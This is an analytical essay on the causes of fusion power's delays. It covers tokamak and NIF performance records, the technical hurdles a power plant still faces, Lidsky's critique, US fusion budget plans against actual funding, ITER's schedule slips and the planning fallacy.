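TFTR still holds the tokamak record for the triple product. (Wurzel and Hsu date the experiment to 1996 in their text but to 17 February 1995 in their table.) The record is above the ideal minimum for breakeven, but Q in that experiment was only 0.16, partly because the plasma, at 43 keV, was too hot. By the balance equation, breakeven at that temperature requires a triple product of about 1.3 × 10²¹, nearly three times the minimum, which occurs at 14 keV. The record value is also for the centre of the plasma, and the outer layers were cooler.

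TFTR's highest Q was 0.28, in May 1994. JET reached a Q of 0.63 on 31 October 1997, when it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating. No tokamak has reached a higher Q. Dean writes that TFTR, JET and the Japanese tokamak JT-60 all reached conditions "approximating" breakeven, which overstates TFTR's result. JT-60 never used tritium, so its researchers could only calculate how much power the same plasma would have produced with it.

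JET later set two records for the fusion energy released in one experiment, with 59 megajoules in December 2021 and 69 megajoules in October 2023, compared with 14 in the 1997 experiment. It reached these larger totals by running for longer at lower power. In 2021 it averaged about 10 megawatts of fusion power over five seconds, from 31 megawatts of heating, so Q was 0.33. In 2023 Q was 0.37. JET's researchers wanted to show that they could hold a steady plasma in conditions useful for ITER, rather than raise the gain. They had by then replaced the machine's carbon wall with metals like those planned for ITER.

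### The National Ignition Facility

Laser fusion is a better test of the physics explanation, because the United States did build the large machine that its scientists asked for.

The lasers became more energetic as researchers learned more. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) traces them from Janus, with 10 joules in 1974, to Shiva, with about 10,000 in 1977. Shiva's infrared light created fast electrons that heated the fuel too early, and warm fuel is harder to compress. Its successor, Nova, could deliver 40,000 joules of ultraviolet light. In 1997 the laboratory broke ground on the National Ignition Facility, which was designed to deliver 1.8 million joules, 1,800 times Nuckolls's original estimate.

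Construction ran late and over budget for reasons that had little to do with fusion physics. In 1999 the US energy secretary announced that the project was on time and on budget. Less than three months later his department admitted that it was two years late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. Admits Laser Program Has Major Flaws* (1999). Congress's audit office put the delay at six years and the overrun at more than $1 billion in GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000), and blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the department. All 192 beams first fired together in March 2009. The final construction cost was $3.5 billion, $1.4 billion above the 1997 estimate, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010).

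The laser then worked, but the fuel did not ignite. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reports that Livermore ran a campaign to achieve ignition by 30 September 2012, and that some of its scientists hoped a power plant design called LIFE could deliver commercial electricity in the 2020s. When the campaign ended, the experiments had reached about one-tenth of ignition conditions, according to Nuclear News (2013). The outer shell of the capsule either drove the fuel inwards too slowly or mixed with it. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, an official of the agency in charge acknowledged that the schedule had relied on computer simulations that were not a good guide.

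Outside reviewers could not tell whether the method would ever work. Optimism had given way to caution by 2016, when AIP reported that the agency would not commit to achieving ignition at the facility. The method succeeded six years later.

Progress since then has come mostly from many small improvements. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) credits better simulations and measuring instruments, smoother capsules and a rise in laser energy from 1.9 to 2.2 megajoules. One change narrowed the laser entrance holes in the metal can from 3.64 to 3.1 millimetres, so that less energy escaped.

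| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

Q rose more than sevenfold between February and August 2021, although the laser energy hardly changed. This was possible because a slightly better capsule, which makes little difference just below the threshold at which the burn spreads through the fuel, can multiply the output just above it. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, only about 0.6 per cent of the laser energy ends up as heat in the small hot spot at the centre of the capsule. The hot spot alone cannot release as much energy as the laser delivers, so breakeven requires the burn to spread into the colder fuel around it. The experiment of April 2025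 repeated a February design with a better capsule and better laser delivery, and the fusion energy rose from 5.0 to 8.6 megajoules.

The facility had passed breakeven eight times by late May 2025 and did so at least twice more that year. An experiment in June released 2.4 megajoules, and one on 1 October released 3.6 megajoules while testing how plutonium parts withstand radiation, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). In March 2026 the record was still 8.6 megajoules.

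Debris has since damaged the laser's optics, and the laboratory has temporarily cut the maximum laser energy to 1.9 megajoules. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, the facility's director, Brunton (2026), attributes the damage to a newly discovered type of debris and to late maintenance funding. Brunton expects an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules of laser energy to begin operating in 2032 if it is funded, and to produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy per shot, a Q of about 12.

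### The electricity used by one shot

The record shot of April 2025 is still a long way from producing electricity. The capacitors that power the laser deliver nearly 330 megajoules for each shot, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Power Conditioning*. The wall-plug gain, counting only this electricity, was therefore

8.6 / 330 ≈ 0.026.

The shot released 10.7 megajoules of heat, including the energy from the laser light. A turbine with 40 per cent efficiency would convert that heat into 4.3 megajoules of electricity, or 1.3 per cent of the electricity the shot used.

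A laser with an efficiency of 10 per cent would need only 21 megajoules of electricity for the same shot, and the turbine would generate a fifth of that amount. With the planned upgrade as well, the turbine would generate about half the electricity the laser used.

### What a power plant still needs

The triple product measures only one aspect of progress. Wurzel and Hsu consider a plant's engineering and economics equally important, and experiments have tested these far less.

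One gap is that no machine has yet bred and recovered its own tritium fuel. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant that generated a gigawatt of electricity would burn more than 100 kilograms of it a year, while the world's civilian stock, mostly a by-product of Canadian-type fission reactors, is a few tens of kilograms. Designers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons inevitably strike the structure instead of the lithium. To make up for these losses, designers add beryllium or lead, which release two neutrons when a fast one hits them.

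The same neutrons damage the plant. Each carries 14.1 million electronvolts, several times more than most neutrons in a fission reactor. They knock atoms in the wall out of place and create helium that makes the metal swell and turn brittle. Fission reactors can reproduce only part of this damage, and no existing source produces enough neutrons at fusion energies to test a wall for the years it would have to last.

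Steady operation is a problem for both methods. A tokamak normally drives its plasma current with a transformer, which can push the current in one direction for only a limited time. In early 2025 China's EAST and France's WEST each held a plasma for more than a thousand seconds, but without tritium and with triple products far below those of the 1990s. JET's high-power experiments lasted seconds, and nobody has yet combined long duration with high fusion power.

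A laser plant firing ten times a second would use 864,000 capsules a day. The National Ignition Facility's results depend on nearly flawless diamond capsules, and workers there have traced defects to shells rattling in a pan while the machine coats them. If a future plant got 200 megajoules from each shot, the level Livermore hopes a successor facility could reach in the 2040s, a turbine would turn this into about 22 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth $2.20 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The capsule and its metal can would have to cost a small fraction of that.

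### Lidsky's critique

The best-known argument that such a plant would not be worth building appeared in "The Trouble with Fusion", which Lawrence Lidsky published in October 1983 in Technology Review, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Lidsky was a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT and an associate director of its fusion centre. He accepted that physicists might well reach breakeven, but he objected to the reactor they would then have to build.

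Lidsky argued that a fusion plant would have to be much larger than a fission plant of the same output. Neutrons carry most of the fusion energy through the wall around the plasma, and the wall can withstand only so much power per square metre. A fission reactor has less of this problem because its heat leaves through the surfaces of tens of thousands of thin fuel rods. The fusion plant would also need costly magnets and a lithium blanket. The neutrons would make its structure radioactive, so people could not go in to repair it, and a more complicated machine would break down more often. Lidsky concluded that electricity companies would not want such a plant, and he urged researchers to look for fuels that release few neutrons.

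In 1989 John Holdren's committee concluded from design studies that fusion electricity could cost about as much as fission electricity, and that with suitable materials fusion's accidents and waste would be much less dangerous than fission's. This gave supporters of fusion an answer on cost and safety, because buyers might accept a larger plant if the committee was right. But the committee was comparing working fission plants with fusion designs, and Lidsky argued that practical difficulties would make real fusion plants worse than their designs.

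Designers of compact tokamaks instead propose stronger magnetic fields. The fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma can grow with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field could allow sixteen times as much power. Newer superconductors make such fields possible, which would allow a smaller machine. But more neutrons would then strike each square metre of wall, which is the limit Lidsky started from.

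His own remedy would make breakeven harder to reach. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a mix of deuterium and helium-3, which releases far fewer neutrons than deuterium and tritium, needs a temperature of 730 million °C and about 48 times the triple product to break even. Their table gives no value for hydrogen and boron, a fuel that releases almost no neutrons.

Many fusion scientists shared part of Lidsky's worry. Dean recalls that they criticized the tokamak's complexity and likely cost, and that "a revolt, of sorts" in the early 1990s slowed the American tokamak programme in favour of other designs. Wurzel and Hsu note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with weaker results so far because they expect those designs to lead to cheaper or more acceptable plants. Whether Lidsky was right about cost is still unknown because no fusion power plant exists yet.

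### How much of the delay physics explains

Three scientists writing in 1996 expected laser fusion to reach ignition by 2005, but it came 17 years late. The delay can be divided roughly by cause. Livermore originally planned to finish the facility in 2002 but took until 2009, and auditors blamed management for most of those seven years. The ignition campaign then missed its 2012 deadline by ten years, even though the machine was built and running. Physics is the main reason for those ten years, although a more cautious laboratory would not have set a deadline that depended on untested simulations. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* reports that a review panel called such deadlines often unrealistic for experimental science.

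Until the late 1960s, plasma leaked from almost every magnetic fusion machine, and physics accounts for most of the delay in that period. It accounts for much less of the delay in the next 25 years, when new tokamaks brought large gains.

The tokamak records have stood for about three decades, and nobody has yet tried to beat them with a larger machine burning deuterium and tritium. The reasons involve budgets more than physics, so the age of the records does not show that physicists have reached a limit. TFTR and JET both date from the mid-1970s, and TFTR closed in the late 1990s. Newer tokamaks such as EAST and South Korea's KSTAR have triple products about one-eightieth of TFTR's, but their builders designed them for long pulses. Japan's JT-60SA, which is somewhat larger than JET and produced its first plasma in 2023, will not use tritium.

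Even the slowdown before the plateau isn't clear evidence that the field was running into difficulty. From 1984 to 1995 the record triple product grew less than sevenfold, after growing 6,000-fold in the previous 15 years. But Alcator C's plasma in 1984 was at 17 million °C, far too cold for a reactor, and the next decade's work raised the temperature almost thirtyfold.

Heat generally takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, and physicists use measurements from existing tokamaks to predict how much longer. Testing those predictions near ignition requires a larger plasma or a much stronger magnetic field than JET's. ITER and SPARC, a private American tokamak, are designed for that test. If their plasmas hold heat as well as predicted, the long plateau will have been mostly due to the delay in building such machines. If the heat escapes faster, one built in the 1990s would probably have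 fallen short too.

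## Budget plans and the funding explanation

American planners in the 1970s saw the Princeton tokamak TFTR as the first in a series of larger machines that would end with a power plant. Congress paid for TFTR but not for its successors. How much of fusion's delay this explains depends on what the planners had promised for the money and whether their cost estimates were right.

### The 1976 plan

In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the US Department of Energy, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan noted that need, intent and funding "are finally decided by others", so it set out five possible paths, called Logics.

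| Path | Pace | Demonstration plant starts | Cost from 1978 until then (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | No total given |
| Logic II | Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Under Logic I, the government would fund research at an arbitrary level to improve basic understanding. The planners warned that at this pace a practical fusion power system "might never be built".

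The plan used Logic III as its reference case and set it out in detail. TFTR would start in mid-1981, followed by a reactor to test ignition in 1985, an experimental reactor producing net electricity in 1991, and the demonstration plant in 1998. Spending, in 1978 dollars, would rise from $410 million in 1978 to a peak of just over $1 billion in 1995.

A faster plan did not always cost more. Logic IV finishes twelve years before Logic II and costs $1.5 billion less, because a programme has to pay for its staff and laboratories every year until the plant opens. In Logic III, only $5.5 billion of the $15.5 billion is for construction, and the rest is for operations and equipment. Logic V costs more because it calls for building more machines at the same time.

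This also shows how a programme could spend money indefinitely and never arrive. Suppose the new machines cost C in total, the laboratories cost r a year to run, and the annual budget is b. The programme can pay for the machines in

years = C / (b − r).

Logic III's budget averages $739 million a year and its running costs average $477 million. That leaves $262 million a year for construction, enough to build the machines in 21 years. If Congress cut the budget by a quarter and running costs stayed the same, the machines would take 71 years. If it cut slightly more than a third, no money would be left for construction. In practice managers would reduce running costs too, but they would then have fewer people to design the next machine.

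The dates also depended on technical results. In 1979 the planners intended to rate the physics and engineering of tokamaks as good, fair or poor, and to choose the next machine accordingly. Under Logic III, an optimistic variant led to a plant in 1995, and a pessimistic one, with an extra experiment, led to a plant in 2005. If the results were poor, the programme would reassess in 1982, and the planners gave no date for a plant. Every variant with a date assumed that each later machine would work well enough to justify the next.

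### The "fusion never" chart

Most people who know the 1976 plan know it from a chart. Six MIT fusion researchers posted it in April 2012 with their answers to questions from readers of the technology website Slashdot, in *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions*. The chart plots annual funding in 2012 dollars. Four curves show funding paths that lead to a reactor, a fifth shows a business-as-usual budget that never does, and a black line shows actual US spending. The researchers, who included Geoff Olynyk and Dennis Whyte, did not say which of them had drawn the chart.

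Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee that prepared the 1976 plan, had already made this comparison in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), where he plotted Logic III against actual budgets in 1978 dollars.

A New Yorker passage that Steger (2021) quotes attributes the phrase "fusion never" to the 1976 study, but the study's wording was the milder "might never". In the same passage, the British physicist Steven Cowley says that the United States has spent close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there".

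The budgets support the main point of the chart. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) lists them year by year, with a price index, in PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*. Converting them to 1978 dollars gives this comparison with the reference case:

| Fiscal year | Logic III ($ million) | Actual ($ million) | Actual as a share of Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 332 | 81% |
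| 1982 | 755 | 328 | 43% |
| 1986 | 794 | 229 | 29% |
| 1990 | 746 | 173 | 23% |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 166 | 16% |
| 1998 | 654 | 105 | 16% |

From 1978 to 1998 the United States spent about $4.6 billion on magnetic fusion, or 30 per cent of what Logic III required.

At first, however, the programme had enough money for a demonstration plant in 2005 and was not on the "never" path. Between 1978 and 1980 it spent about $957 million, slightly more than the $923 million that Logic II called for in those years. It fell behind because Logic II's budget was due to keep growing and the actual budget did not.

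### The 1980 Act and the cuts that followed

Congress at first wanted fusion developed faster than the agencies running the programme did. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for Congress's research service, Rowberg (2000) recounts that the administration chose a slower pace than Logic III in 1976 and told a congressional committee to expect a demonstration plant between 2005 and 2010. The committee called this slippage unacceptable and added money. In 1979 a House committee asked for plans that would deliver a plant by 1995 or by 2000. Each plan would cost about $12 billion in 1981 dollars, but annual spending would peak at more than $1 billion for the faster plan and $700 million for the slower one. Rowberg thinks these annual sums are probably why the department did not speed up.

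Representative Mike McCormack then introduced a bill to accelerate the programme. The Department of Energy opposed his first version as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). President Carter signed a revised version in October 1980. The US Congress's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* set goals of operating an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". The plant did not have to produce electricity at a competitive price. Congress declared that progress was limited by funds "rather than technical barriers", and that speeding it up would require budget increases of 25 per cent in both 1982 and 1983 and a doubling of the budget within seven years.

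But the Act left funding to the annual budget laws, which soon fell short of the amounts it implied. For 1983 the Act implied $616 million and the programme got $466 million, 24 per cent less, according to GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). By then the department had dropped the engineering device and the demonstration plant, and planned a single reactor of intermediate size instead. For 1988 the Act implied $788 million, and the actual budget was $331 million.

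In 1992 dollars, the magnetic fusion budget peaked at $667 million in 1977. It was still $617 million in 1984 but had dropped to $338 million by 1990. The next big cut came in 1996, when Congress was trying to reduce federal spending and had lost patience with delays to ITER. According to Dean, the budget fell from $365 million to $244 million in one year. Congress then had TFTR closed and took the United States out of ITER in 1998. A tokamak that Princeton had planned as TFTR's successor was also cancelled.

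From 1996, the American government's restructured fusion programme had no target date for a demonstration plant, so it could no longer be behind schedule in building one. In 1999 the White House official who examined its budget told a fusion meeting that his office saw fusion as a science programme, not an energy technology programme.

### New prices in 1987 and 1990

While the budgets were falling, two reports estimated the remaining work. The first was *Starpower* (1987), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Its *Executive Summary* found that it would take at least 20 years, under the best circumstances, to learn whether building a prototype commercial reactor was possible or desirable, and at least 30 years to demonstrate one. The 30 years in newspaper accounts of the study referred to a working prototype. The office did not expect fusion to supply a significant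 share of American electricity before the middle of the 21st century. It cited an estimate that the research needed to decide whether to build the prototype would cost about $20 billion worldwide.

The second report was *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990). Its eight authors included Dean and the heads of fusion research at several American laboratories. They restated the 1976 estimate as about $36 billion in 1990 dollars, including money already spent. Their own total was $29 billion, because they had narrowed the programme and expected other countries to share the cost of ITER. The United States had spent $11 billion of this, so $18 billion remained. Under their plan, a demonstration plant could start in 2020 if the annual budget rose to about $600 million by the mid-1990s.

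The same year, an official advisory panel recommended 2025 as the target date and assumed a 1996 budget of $620 million. Congress provided 39 per cent of that.

Between the 1976 and 1990 plans, the date of the demonstration plant moved from 1998 to 2020. It slipped 22 years in 14 years, a rate of 1.6, whereas a project that stops for lack of money slips at a rate of 1. But the 1990 plan requested much less per year. Its $600 million was worth about $330 million in 1978 dollars, less than half of Logic III's average. A programme with a smaller annual budget takes longer, so the higher rate does not show that scientists had discovered new obstacles.

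### Why the budgets fell

In 1987, the Office of Technology Assessment blamed Congress's cuts to fusion funding on the federal deficit and a loss of public urgency about energy. It wrote that the change in the programme's fortunes had not resulted from "poor technical performance or a more pessimistic evaluation of fusion's prospects". The funding explanation would be much weaker if Congress had cut the money because the experiments were failing. The office did not depend on fusion money, so its judgement carries more weight than that of the laboratories.

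Federal spending on energy technology research also fell, from about $9.9 billion in 1978 to $1.9 billion in 1998 in 2020 dollars, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?*. The fall was 81 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for magnetic fusion over the same period. Congress was evidently losing interest in new energy sources generally once oil became cheap again.

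But Rowberg, writing with thirteen more years of evidence, found that Congress's disappointment with the dates did play a part. In 1984 a House committee was troubled to hear from the Department of Energy that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, when the Act had promised a demonstration plant in 20. In 1989 Congress noted that the date was still receding. In Rowberg's view, the turning point was the realization that a commercial plant would take several more decades, after which Congress stopped mentioning target dates and began to steer the programme towards basic science.

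Cheap oil and deficits started the decline in the fusion programme's funding. The decline pushed the dates back, and the later dates made its funding harder to defend. The optimistic promises of the 1970s probably made this worse. If Congress had been told from the start to expect fusion to take 50 years, it might have given less money, but it would have had less reason to feel let down.

### Whether the money would have been enough

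Even with full funding, Logic III would have met its date only if the planners had estimated the machines' costs correctly. TFTR, the only large machine in their sequence that was built, came fairly close to their estimates. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, about 18 months late, and its cost rose from the $215 million that Congress authorized in 1975 to $314 million. That increase was smaller than general inflation over those years, although the $215 million may have already allowed for some inflation.

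TFTR fell further short of its backers' expectations. In 1983 the department hoped to reach breakeven with it in 1986, but by 1987 the experiments had slipped four years, to 1990. When the machine ran with a full fuel mixture in the 1990s, its best Q was 0.28, just over a quarter of breakeven. Tight budgets may explain some of the delay, but they do not easily explain the low Q, since Congress had paid for the machine.

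The cost estimates for later machines soon looked much too low. In 1976 the planners allowed $800 million for the experimental power reactor, or about $1.4 billion in 1989 dollars. In 1989 the designers of ITER, which had a similar place in the sequence but would not generate electricity, put its capital cost at $4.9 billion. The two designs differ, but the estimate had grown about three and a half times before construction started, and ITER's cost has risen a great deal since. The estimate for the demonstration plant rose from $1.2 billion in the 1976 plan (about $2.2 billion in 1990 dollars) to $4 billion in the 1990 plan.

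If all of Logic III's construction estimates were too low by the same factor as the experimental reactor's, the programme would have needed about $29 billion in 1978 dollars instead of $15.5 billion, and the planned budget would have run out roughly halfway through. The calculation is crude, because TFTR suggests that the estimates for the nearest-term machines were more accurate. Still, the 1998 date looks unlikely even if Congress had funded the plan in full.

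The people who made the estimates also had a stake in them. ERDA's fusion division wrote the 1976 plan, and most of the outside scientists it consulted worked at laboratories or universities it funded. They included Lawrence Lidsky, who published his critique of fusion reactors seven years later. Dean had a leading part in the 1976 plan, the 1990 plan and the 2004 chart, so the three are not independent.

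Robert Bussard, who had helped run the government programme in the early 1970s, gave a harsher account. In a letter that Bowery (2017) reproduces, he wrote that he and two colleagues had raised the budget for large tokamaks so they could divert 20 per cent of it to new ideas that the main laboratories would not try. He complained that their successors "thought the big program was real". Bussard was by then campaigning for alternatives to the tokamak, and the letter is his own recollection, so it is weak evidence of anyone else's motives. But if he described his own motives accurately, at least one of the people behind the growth in funding did not believe in the official route to a power plant.

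### "About $80 billion away"

The MIT researchers who posted the chart proposed measuring the distance to fusion in money rather than years. They wrote that a working power plant was "about $80-billion away", counting spending worldwide. At the 2012 rate of spending, that meant about 40 years.

The funding explanation is a useful correction to the thirty-year joke because it shows how a date can recede while the work advances. If it is right, the remaining cost should shrink as the world spends money on fusion, but the published estimates do not show this. The 1987 estimate was $20 billion worldwide, without a demonstration plant. Adding the $4 billion plant from the 1990 plan and roughly doubling the total to account for inflation by 2012 gives a little under $50 billion. After another 25 years of research, the MIT group's estimate was $80 billion. The remaining cost seems to have grown,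 as the remaining time did, although the estimates come from different people and may not cover the same work.

The group doubted that anyone could build a working reactor in less than a decade, even with unlimited funds, because each machine depends on lessons from the one before. A crash programme would have to start building before those lessons were available and try several designs at once in case some failed. They suggested that a well-funded American programme would take about 20 years to reach a demonstration plant, compared with the 22 years that the 1976 planners had allowed in their reference case.

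The researchers admitted that their case for more money "sounds self-serving". The government was proposing to close the tokamak they all worked on, and they asked readers to write to Congress. They also called fusion's reputation for lateness undeserved, apart from a few over-optimistic predictions in the 1950s, but later predictions were over-optimistic too. In 1967 a congressional committee endorsed the government's target of proving fusion feasible within 10 or 11 years, and in 1971 officials told the committee that 1980 was possible with adequate funding. The budget then rose more than tenfold during the 1970s, but feasibility was still unproven in 1980.

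### What an unfunded plan can prove

The 1976 plan set out the budget needed for a power plant by 1998, and the government paid less than a third of it. The planners therefore should not be blamed for the missing plant in the way that Homi Bhabha can be blamed for the absence of one in 1975. Listing 1998 as a failed prediction without mentioning the budget misreports the plan.

The funding explanation cannot show that more money would have produced fusion power. Dean wrote in 2004 that magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition by then if the government had built the compact ignition experiment proposed in the late 1980s. He may be right, but people had also predicted that TFTR would reach breakeven, and it did not. Laser fusion did get its large machine, paid for from the nuclear weapons budget, but achieved ignition many years later than its supporters expected. Other countries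 accounted for about two-thirds of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and none of them has built a fusion power plant either.

The planners gave a date for each level of funding but no odds on which level Congress would choose, so their plan was not a forecast of when fusion power would arrive. In 1976 there were already reasons to doubt the faster paths. Congress had withdrawn its support for doubling the fusion budget in the late 1960s, and the administration rejected Logic III's pace the same year ERDA published it.

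## Slipping schedules at ITER and fusion companies

Congress paid less than a third of what the 1976 plan required, so the plan can't be used to judge whether fusion planners were too optimistic. Projects that received their funding are a better test. The largest is ITER, the tokamak that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. Its designers intend it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. Private investors have put billions of dollars into companies that promise electricity much sooner.

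### ITER's successive dates

ITER began at a 1985 summit, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to develop fusion together. According to the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the United States left in 1998 over the €10 billion price. The other partners halved the cost with a new design in 2001, and talks about the site later stalled for 18 months. Money and politics caused much of the delay in those years. The partners signed a treaty in 2006 that gave the project an organization, a site and a commitment to pay, so the dates set after that are a fairer test of the planners' forecasts.

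ITER's schedules have two main milestones. First plasma tests whether the machine can make a plasma at all. Deuterium–tritium operation is the start of experiments with the fuel that ITER needs to reach its target gain.

| Schedule | First plasma | Deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | |
| Before July 2010 | 2018 | 2026 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| About 2012 | 2020 | |
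| November 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| June 2024 | Replaced by research operation in 2034 | 2039 |

The 2018 and 2026 dates come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. ITER (2010) and ITER (2016) announced the next two full schedules.

First plasma slipped nine years in the decade to 2016, or 0.9 years per year. It then slipped from 2025 to 2034, another nine years in less than eight, but the milestones planned for those two dates are very different. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) describes the first plasma planned for 2025 as a brief test with hydrogen, at less than 1 per cent of the full plasma current. The machine would have lacked important parts, such as the divertor that absorbs the plasma's exhaust heat. In 2034, it will start with those parts and go straight into 27 months of research. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, called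 the 2025 plasma "rather symbolic".

Milestones that kept the same meaning give these rates:

| Milestone | Change in date | Period | Slippage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium–tritium operation | 2027 to 2035 | 2010–2016 | 1.3 |
| Deuterium–tritium operation | 2035 to 2039 | 2016–2024 | 0.5 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 to 2036 | 2016–2024 | 0.4 |

The 2024 delay was therefore about four years for the main experiments, rather than the decade in the headlines. But that figure leaves out the eight years that ITER's planners had already added in the 2016 schedule. From 2010 to 2024 the deuterium–tritium date slipped 12 years, or almost 0.9 years per year, so the experiments went from about 17 years away to 15. If the date kept slipping by 0.5 years per year, they would start in about 2054. At the rate since 2010, they would be more than a century away.

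Even the latest dates are not fully settled. The European Court of Auditors puts the start of research operation in 2035, a year later than ITER does, and notes that ITER's governing council adopted the 2024 schedule as a working plan without formally approving it. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, writes that the council has signalled its "overall approval".

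### What delayed ITER

ITER has never run a plasma, so unexpected behavior in its own plasma cannot have delayed it. Its managers and critics cite four other kinds of causes, and the dates limit how much of the delay each can explain.

ITER's first problem was poor management. In 2014 an independent report described the project as being in "a malaise" and called for a management overhaul. Two years later the European Parliament's budget committee unanimously refused to recommend approving the EU's ITER accounts because of overruns, delays and mismanagement (EU Reporter, *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project*, 2016). The project is also harder to manage because the partners contribute mostly components instead of cash, so parts that must fit together to within millimetres come from factories on three continents.

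Some of those parts were defective. Nuclear Engineering International reports that chlorine left over from manufacturing cracked the cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the superconducting magnets. Workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe. Sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, had also warped during welding, leaving gaps and misalignments of up to two centimetres at the joints. One 440-tonne module was already in the assembly pit, and crews had to lift it out and take it apart.

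The French nuclear safety authority added to the delay in early 2022, when it briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. It has since also saved the project time by agreeing to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, an exemption ITER (2026) announced in June 2026.

The pandemic closed factories, held up shipping and made it harder to inspect parts. By October 2020, ITER's managers knew they could not achieve first plasma in 2025, but they didn't publish a replacement date until 2024.

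ITER has not published how many years each cause added to the delay. But the 2016 schedule already included eight of the 12 years that deuterium–tritium operation has slipped since 2010. The pandemic, the halt in 2022 and the repairs came later, so they can explain at most about a third of the slip. Most of the rest must come from management, from the difficulty of designing and making parts that nobody had made before, and from schedules that allowed too little time for this work. In its 2024 account, ITER admitted that some of the planning was "too optimistic".

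ITER's estimated cost has also risen repeatedly, from €5 billion in 2001 to about €15 billion in 2010. By 2018 construction costs were 82 per cent above the 2010 estimate, according to Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors’ concerns* (2018). At the end of 2024 the EU's agency for ITER expected to spend €25.8 billion on its share, up from €21.2 billion a year earlier. The auditors attribute the increase mainly to the 2024 schedule. Nobody has published a reliable total, because each partner pays for its own components at its own prices. The partners kept paying as the estimates rose, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for the delays since 2006.

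### ITER in late 2026

ITER is now about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). On 25 and 26 November 2026, crews lowered the seventh of the nine modules that form the ring into place, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. All the large parts for the machine's core have arrived, according to Luo's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (2026). ITER expects to install the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027, and workers will then weld the sections into a single sealed chamber.

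Barabaschi also reports a schedule performance index of 1.0 and a cost performance index of 1.1 for 2024 and 2025. The first is the value of the work done divided by the value of the work planned by then, and the second is the value of the work done divided by its actual cost. ITER was thus on schedule and getting about 10 per cent more work for its money than planned.

This is good evidence that the managers can now keep to a plan from one year to the next, but weaker evidence that the project will meet its 2034 date. When the council endorsed the 2016 schedule, it also noted that the project had met all 19 of that year's milestones so far "on time and on budget". Four years later, the project could no longer meet the schedule's main date. The welding, the tests of the complete machine and the first plasmas are all still to come, and no one has done any of them at this scale.

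### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who named the planning fallacy, explained it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). People usually estimate how long a project will take by imagining the steps and adding up the time. They rarely imagine the many things that could go wrong, since each is unlikely on its own. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that they all do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Planners could allow for this by finding out how long similar projects took, but they tend to see their own project as a special case.

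Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses to predict when they would submit them.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Prediction if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| Prediction if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

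The theses took 64 per cent longer than the students' best guesses, and a week longer than their average worst-case estimate. Only about 30 per cent of the students finished by the date they had predicted. In another experiment, people who predicted how long somebody else would take tended to overestimate the time.

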